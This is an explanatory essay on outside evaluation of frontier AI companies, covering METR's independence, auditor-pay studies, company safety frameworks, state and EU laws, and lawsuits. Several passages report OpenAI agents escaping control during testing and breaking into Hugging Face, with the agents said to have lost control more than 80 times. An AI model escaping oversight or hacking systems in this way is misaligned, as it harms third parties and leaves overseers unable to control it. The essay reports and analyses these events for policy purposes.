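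More organisations now want to act as outside evaluators. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading companies. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI told Curi that many current evaluations look only at performance, which may be right, but Booz Allen competes with the evaluators it is criticising.

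### Gyges's case against METR

When Dario Amodei called for embedded evaluators on 12 September, he compared them to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Four days later, the newsletter essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only powers that Anthropic can take back.

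Gyges considers the social ties the most serious problem. The essay quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with staff from AI labs. Gyges goes further than the statement, comparing METR with an accountant who has lived with or dated the people being audited, and thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under accountants' rules.

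Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. On that timeline, his board seat was not a conflict of interest in that investigation, but it would be in the next one. Curi also reports that an Anthropic employee had recently moved to METR. AI companies and safety officials respond that the field has always been small and that people from the leading labs are well suited to evaluating models.

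Gyges's figure of about 35 METR employees is probably right. METR's staff page names 27 technical and six operations staff, and has separate sections for leadership and policy. Gyges exaggerates in saying that only a tiny fraction of them evaluate models, since six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices a month later. But METR skipped a direct evaluation of GPT-5.5 for lack of capacity, and Anthropic employs thousands of people.

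METR confirms that it takes free tokens and calls the amount "significant". It uses them for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Tokens used to test a company's model are little more than access, but those used for METR's other research are closer to a donation. Gyges estimates that METR could resell the tokens for many millions of dollars, while conceding that it never would. METR doesn't give their value on its funding page, so readers can't tell how much of its budget they replace.

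The funding argument concerns Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI. Gyges notes that its main donors are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving also funded the organisation from which METR split off. Gyges writes that METR recently received $10 million from a programme funded by Coefficient Giving at the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

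Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the $10 million would end up at METR, but admits to having no proof. METR's donor list names neither RAND nor Coefficient Giving, but it ends with "many others", so it doesn't show whether METR received the money. METR refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. The rule doesn't mention investors, so it wouldn't necessarily exclude the money Gyges describes.

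Gyges's smaller claim that METR's employees draw "non-profit salaries" appears to be wrong, because METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with those of top AI labs. That pay gives METR's staff somewhat less financial reason to hope for a job at a company they evaluate, although base salaries don't include shares.

Gyges is right that Anthropic can end the arrangement. A bank can't dismiss its government supervisor, and the supervisor can have people prosecuted. Gyges also calls METR complicit in Amodei's comparison for not correcting it, but METR had said publicly, well before the essay, that it did not claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight.

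METR and Anthropic have answered such criticism mainly through general policies. METR says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its assessments. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators rule out equity, financial dependence and operational dependence. METR meets the condition on equity if its staff hold no shares, but a team that works in Anthropic's offices, on Anthropic's equipment and partly with Anthropic's tokens has some operational dependence.

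Anthropic has also brought in other evaluators, which makes it less reliant on METR's judgement. The largest, Accenture, has its own conflicts of interest. Anthropic pays it and describes it as a firm that helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so Accenture also benefits when customers trust the models.

Whether Gyges's "no" is right depends on what counts as a check. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, and Anthropic can end METR's work there. But if a check only has to find and publish something the company would rather have put differently, METR met that standard in November, when its team, equivalent to 2.5 full-time employees, contradicted the August risk report.

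### Auditors whom the audited firm pays

The evidence on whether fees compromise the independence of financial auditors in the United States is mixed. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) examined financially distressed companies and found no significant evidence that auditors who earned more from a client for non-audit work were less willing to warn that the client might fail. The researchers suggested that the fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed the fees. AI evaluators also have reputations to protect, but investors who lose money on a failed company can sue its auditor, and nobody has a comparable claim against METR.

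Credit ratings show a clearer effect. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors paid it, and the difference disappeared once issuers paid both agencies.

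An experiment in Gujarat, India, comes closest to testing a remedy. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that these auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had some measurements repeated. They later added a bonus for accuracy. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories polluted less.

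The Gujarat reform changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. METR's arrangement resembles only one of those changes, since the company doesn't pay the evaluator. Companies still choose their evaluators, and nobody routinely repeats METR's work. Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic is closer to the old system in Gujarat, though Accenture has a large reputation to lose.

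### Cotra's case for public evidence

Cotra, writing in a personal capacity and not for METR, thinks much of the talk of auditing AI companies is premature. An auditor compares a claim with a standard, but Cotra argues that on the risk of losing control of AI, there is no settled standard, and no company publishes a set of claims that covers all the important questions. Cotra concludes that outsiders should spend less effort verifying what companies have said and more producing evidence as scientists do, by forming a hypothesis about a risk and looking for ways to test it.

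They should also publish as much of that evidence as they can. Cotra expects three benefits:

- Companies would learn from one another. Their researchers already read rivals' system cards, but the cards lack the detail needed to copy a safety method, and private sharing between competitors is legally and socially difficult.
- Scientists outside the industry could take part in setting standards. A catastrophe would harm them too, but they gain much less than the companies' employees do from moving fast.
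- Readers could judge the evaluators. A friendly or incompetent evaluator can hide behind a bare verdict, but has a harder time when the methods and evidence are public.

Showing readers the evidence is the best available answer to Gyges's concern about personal ties, because readers who can see the evidence don't need to know who is friends with whom. But publishing enough detail for other companies to copy a safety method conflicts directly with the companies' reason for redacting, since the same detail may also help a rival train a stronger model.

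Cotra concedes that perfect transparency is impossible and offers METR's report on the Hugging Face attack as a good approximation. In it, METR described its methods but withheld its prompts and code. Cotra writes that a careful reader can interpret the report about as well as METR can. That seems generous, since OpenAI let METR publish only a few extracts from the agents' reasoning.

The lack of a standard also matters less for some claims than for others. Even without a theory of AI risk, an auditor can check whether a test environment is connected to the internet, whether the monitors are switched on, or whether all sixteen employees answered a survey question. Several of the errors that came to light in 2026 were of this kind. Ordinary auditing could catch such errors now, although the overall level of risk remains the open scientific problem that Cotra describes.

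Public evidence is also of limited use if nobody can reproduce it. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators get much of their best information from a company's employees, who have to consider their jobs. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

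OpenAI attributed the dismissals to a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

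The two accounts may be partly compatible, because a researcher can have a duty to talk to an evaluator and still share something the company's rules forbid. The public doesn't know what information was involved or exactly which rules applied, so it can't tell whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable policy or punished someone for being candid.

Whoever is right, an OpenAI employee who has a worrying result and isn't sure whether METR may see it now has a strong reason to say nothing. Even without such a case, METR had managed only one staff interview for its 2025 pilot review at Anthropic. Clear written permission to answer an evaluator's questions would help, because employees would no longer have to guess what they may say.

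### Little credit for a second measurement

Independent researchers don't need to please a company to keep their jobs, but they have little to gain from the most useful routine work because journals and conferences favor new results. An academic who repeats a company's safety test and gets the same score has only confirmed the company's result, for a model that customers may already have stopped using.

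Evidence from other fields suggests that researchers get little reward for checking published results. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) examined large replication projects in psychology, economics and general science. Papers that failed to replicate had more citations than papers that replicated, and the gap did not shrink after the failures became public. Only 12% of later citations of the failed papers mentioned the failure. A researcher who spends months on a replication can't count on anyone noticing, even when it overturns a well-known result.

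Researchers get attention for breaking a safeguard, for example with a jailbreak that works 99% of the time, while failed attacks usually go unpublished. Published attacks will therefore tend to look stronger than a typical attempt, much as companies' published defences tend to look stronger than they are. The two biases don't cancel out, because they affect different claims. Outsiders have often shown that models can be misused but have rarely confirmed that a model lacks a dangerous ability, which would require expensive tests and produce a dull result.

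Outside testers also take personal risks. They can lose their accounts, and those early in their careers may worry about hurting their chances of working for one of the companies later. Testing openly downloadable models doesn't require an account, which may be one reason so much independent safety testing concerns models like DeepSeek's. The strongest closed models are the riskiest and most expensive for outsiders to test, even though independent checks would matter most for them.

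Some of these incentives would be easy to change. Conferences could accept replications of safety tests as a separate category, and funders could pay for them before anyone knows the result. A company confident in its safety claims would also lose little by offering a technical safe harbour, which includes a promise not to close the accounts of good-faith testers.

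## What companies have promised and what the law requires

Outsiders see much of what they see because the companies allow it, but promises and laws now oblige the companies to do some things. A company that makes a safety claim can have four separate duties, which people often confuse:

- to publish a document, such as a safety framework or a system card
- to tell the truth in what it publishes
- to disclose whether outsiders tested the model
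- to submit to an outside test or audit

A company can fulfil one duty and ignore the rest. For example, xAI's card for Grok 4.1 names no outside tester. If there was none, a duty to disclose outside testing would only have required xAI to say so.

### Promises the companies wrote themselves

A safety framework is a set of promises in the company's own words. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment by the research group SaferAI, scored 12 of them against 65 criteria taken mostly from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. A company that copied the best practice of each competitor would have scored 54%.

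The frameworks' wording matters more than their total scores, because most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. Commitments worded this way are hard to break. Checks on the company are mostly weak or optional. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and even Anthropic doesn't require anyone to repeat its results. The scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than it promises.

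Some companies also pay for outside certification. Anthropic's list of voluntary commitments includes a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. The certificate covers the company's management system, so a reader can't use it to check whether a claim about a particular model is true.

The broadest promise so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

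1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The third layer is a promise to submit to outside checking, but the auditor reports to the company's board, and Mascellino mentions no promise to publish the findings. The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, and Basu (2026) summed up the terms the same way in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. An earlier set of White House commitments, from 2023, included no way to monitor whether companies kept them.

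Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed in May 2026 to let the US government test their models through CAISI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). In August the White House reviewed a voluntary framework for such tests with the companies and decided not to publish it, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. A company can therefore truthfully announce that its model went through government testing without the public knowing what the test required.

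### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and disclose what part outside evaluators played, though they don't have to use any.

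SB 53 prohibits a developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. This exception would probably protect a company that miscounts a staff survey, as Anthropic did in its February risk report. Only California's attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to these rules.

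*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify what the companies say. The verification is less developed so far, as SB 53 gives no official the power to test a model. Singer and colleagues write that California needs to strengthen its system of evaluation.

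SB 53 also did not cover the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. One likely reason is that the law defines a "catastrophic risk" as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake. He had also written SB 1047, a stricter bill with yearly outside audits, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the break-in.

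New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law but gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, rather than 15 days. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post arguing for an amendment, points out that New York leaves the use of outside assessors almost entirely to the developer.

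### The European code and its two exceptions

The European Union's AI Act, as written, goes further. It legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers can show that they comply by following the code of practice, though signing it is voluntary.

A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test its model in addition to its own tests. There are two exceptions:

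- The model is at least as safe, with respect to the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process.
- The company looked early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Both exceptions could apply often. Under the first, the company makes the initial judgement about whether a model is similar enough. Companies now release new versions every few weeks and can present many of them as small changes. The second exception depends on a shortage of evaluators, which already exists.

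Signatories must explain to the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, how they chose their outside evaluators or why they used none. They send the office their full model reports but have to publish a summary only where this helps to assess or reduce the risk.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to test it, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for giving it misleading information. Nearly all the testing described so far depends on an invitation from the company, but the Commission can use these powers without one. No public case yet shows how strictly the Commission will interpret the two exceptions.

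### Illinois requires an audit from 2028

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law, explains each deviation and recommends improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A company that skips the audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation.

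The auditor must get access to all the materials it needs, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). In METR's assessment at Anthropic, by contrast, the company could decline individual requests.

The auditor checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework, which the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) calls its "own standards". If a company's framework requires ten tests before a release, the auditor can confirm that all ten took place. The summary by Levi and colleagues mentions no duty to run any others, or to judge whether the ten were any good. An opinion piece in The Korea Times (2026) therefore goes a little too far in describing the audit requirement as the first time an American government had required someone other than the company to check an AI company's safety claims.

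| | Publish | Tell the truth | Disclose outside testing | Submit to outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | No known duty | General law only | No known duty | Promised, but not legally binding |
| California, since January 2026 | Framework, and a report with each new model | Yes, with a good-faith exception | Yes | No |
| New York, from January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California | No |
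| Illinois, main duties from January 2028 | Framework, reports and redacted audit | Much as in California | Yes | Yearly audit of compliance |
| EU code, enforceable since August 2026 | Mostly to the AI Office | Fines for misleading the regulator | To the AI Office | Yes, with two exceptions |

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

Under SB 53, a company can break the law by violating its own safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear, and accusations against OpenAI show why.

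In February 2026 a watchdog claimed that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim*, 2026).

In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made a more detailed accusation. Nolan and Forlini (2026) describe its argument in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. In May OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duty. The framework committed OpenAI to assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assign each risk a tier from one to three. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no such tiers.

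OpenAI assessed these models under its older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. But according to the Midas Project, that framework doesn't cover loss of control, the risk that the July incident had made prominent.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit specific regulations. It did not say in its reply whether it had assigned the tiers. It may have assigned them without publishing them, in which case the dispute would be about whether it had promised to publish them. Outsiders can't tell whether the tiers were assigned, but an auditor could find out by asking for one document.

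The attorney general has made no public finding on either accusation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan and Forlini that companies are free to choose their own rules and only have to follow them. This arrangement rewards vague rules. OpenAI could be accused because it had written a specific rule, while a company whose framework consists of things it "may consider" would have been safe. A company can also rewrite a rule before breaking it. Anthropic made its biology threshold harder to reach in this way, and Illinois will only require a company to publish such a change and a justification within 30 days.

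### Laws against deception

Older laws against deceiving customers also apply to safety claims, even in states without an AI law. They can make a voluntary promise enforceable, because a company that announces an outside audit and never commissions one may be misleading the public.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported. The FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models. Unlike METR, the FTC can compel companies to answer. But it has accused neither company of deception, and if it closes the inquiry, the public may never see what it collects.

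California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September over the Hugging Face break-in and sued the company on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it was ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies.

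The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so the state doesn't need to show a catastrophic risk.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the lawsuit revealed that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint contrasts this with the 27 incidents that OpenAI had disclosed publicly. The two counts may use different definitions of an incident, and the state complains that OpenAI refused to give details of the full set. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes the state as saying that it instead received public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen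 messages. A subpoena therefore doesn't guarantee the kind of access that METR got at Anthropic.

An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that California's lawsuit appears to single out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The spokesperson also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published. The objection to being singled out is fair, but it doesn't address whether the earlier assurances were true.

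The state wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and give up any profits from them, and to penalize each of two defendants up to $2,500 per violation. The order to stop would probably matter more than the money. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total at most $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), a trivial sum for OpenAI, but they would be far larger if it counted every customer who read a misleading statement.

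Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* reports that the state sued in June under its consumer protection law, claiming that the company had suppressed internal safety warnings about ChatGPT. That case is about harm to ChatGPT's users, not tests for dangerous abilities. A coalition of 15 states has demanded more transparency about the break-in. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* states that OpenAI "released" the experimental model in July, although most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI used only for internal research. Officials checking a safety claim need to know whether the model was released or only used internally.

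### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing exposes its safety claims to a stricter law. People who buy shares in such an offering can sue the company over a material misstatement in the filing without having to prove that it meant to deceive them. The banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they investigated with reasonable care, which gives them a reason to check the filing's statements about safety.

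In November, Anthropic amended its filing to say that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on its overall pace and its forecasts, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Forecasts are harder to prove false than observations, but US law protects them less in a first share offering than when they come from a company already on the stock market.

This pushes a company towards disclosing more risk, because investors sue over bad news that a company left out but rarely over a warning that proved unnecessary. In a system card, the same company may prefer to reassure, so it is useful to compare the two documents. However, the law protects investors, so it covers a safety claim only if the claim would matter to someone deciding whether to buy the shares, and a misreported biology test might not.

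The Securities and Exchange Commission reviews these filings and can ask a company to change them. It publishes its letters and the company's replies, but only some weeks after the review ends. The letters may then show whether the commission's staff had anything to do with Anthropic's change of wording.

As of early December 2026, no regulator is publicly known to have made a frontier AI company correct a published safety claim. The California suit could lead to the first such correction, but the court has not ruled yet.

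### Should audits be compulsory?

Compulsory audits would remove some of the weaknesses of voluntary ones. A company couldn't quietly withdraw after a damaging private report, as it could in METR's four-company pilot. A careful company also wouldn't be the only one to have its failures published. *AI Audits*, a memo comparing the EU code with several US state bills, adds that insurers, customers and company boards could rely on a regular audit. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Illinois law, which suggests they don't expect it to hurt them much.

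Cost is the weakest objection for companies of this size. If a yearly audit cost $5 million, that would be 1% of the revenue of the smallest company required to have one. METR sought about that much for each of its main workstreams in 2026. Companies could also save money by reusing evidence for several laws, as the memo proposes.

The lack of standards is a much better objection. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) argued before Illinois passed its law that nobody licenses AI auditors, certifies them or sets widely recognised rules for their work. The Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but none exist yet for frontier AI safety. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for could approve a company that deserves a bad report, which would be worse than no audit because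 people would trust the approval. Supporters can answer that the 2028 start date leaves time to write standards, and that few people will write them until a law creates the demand.

Qualified people may be harder to find than money. Auditing six companies as thoroughly as METR examined Anthropic would take one person three to four years, so a few dozen people could do it. But they would need to understand frontier models and have no ties to the companies, and the field is small. By the time the Carnegie report on California's law came out, one of its 13 authors had moved to Anthropic, two to Coefficient Giving, and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

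A yearly audit would also lag behind new models, as journal review does. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes the related argument that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against writing particular tests into law, but it is less convincing against auditing, since an auditor can check each year's practices against that year's framework without a fixed list of tests.

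Congress is considering several proposals to require outside evaluation, but none has become law. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a bipartisan discussion draft from June, addresses the lack of standards. According to DLA Piper, it would have the federal government license and oversee "independent verification organizations" and require large developers to hire one for their audits. Virginia has passed a law requiring state officials to study whether such a system would work.

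*The strongest AI bills yet*, by Hashim, Irwin and Ford, compares three of the more recent proposals, all of which would set up evaluations under a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The SAFE AI Act would go furthest by placing government evaluators inside the companies, so Anthropic could no longer choose its evaluators or end their work. The bill has one Republican backer so far, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
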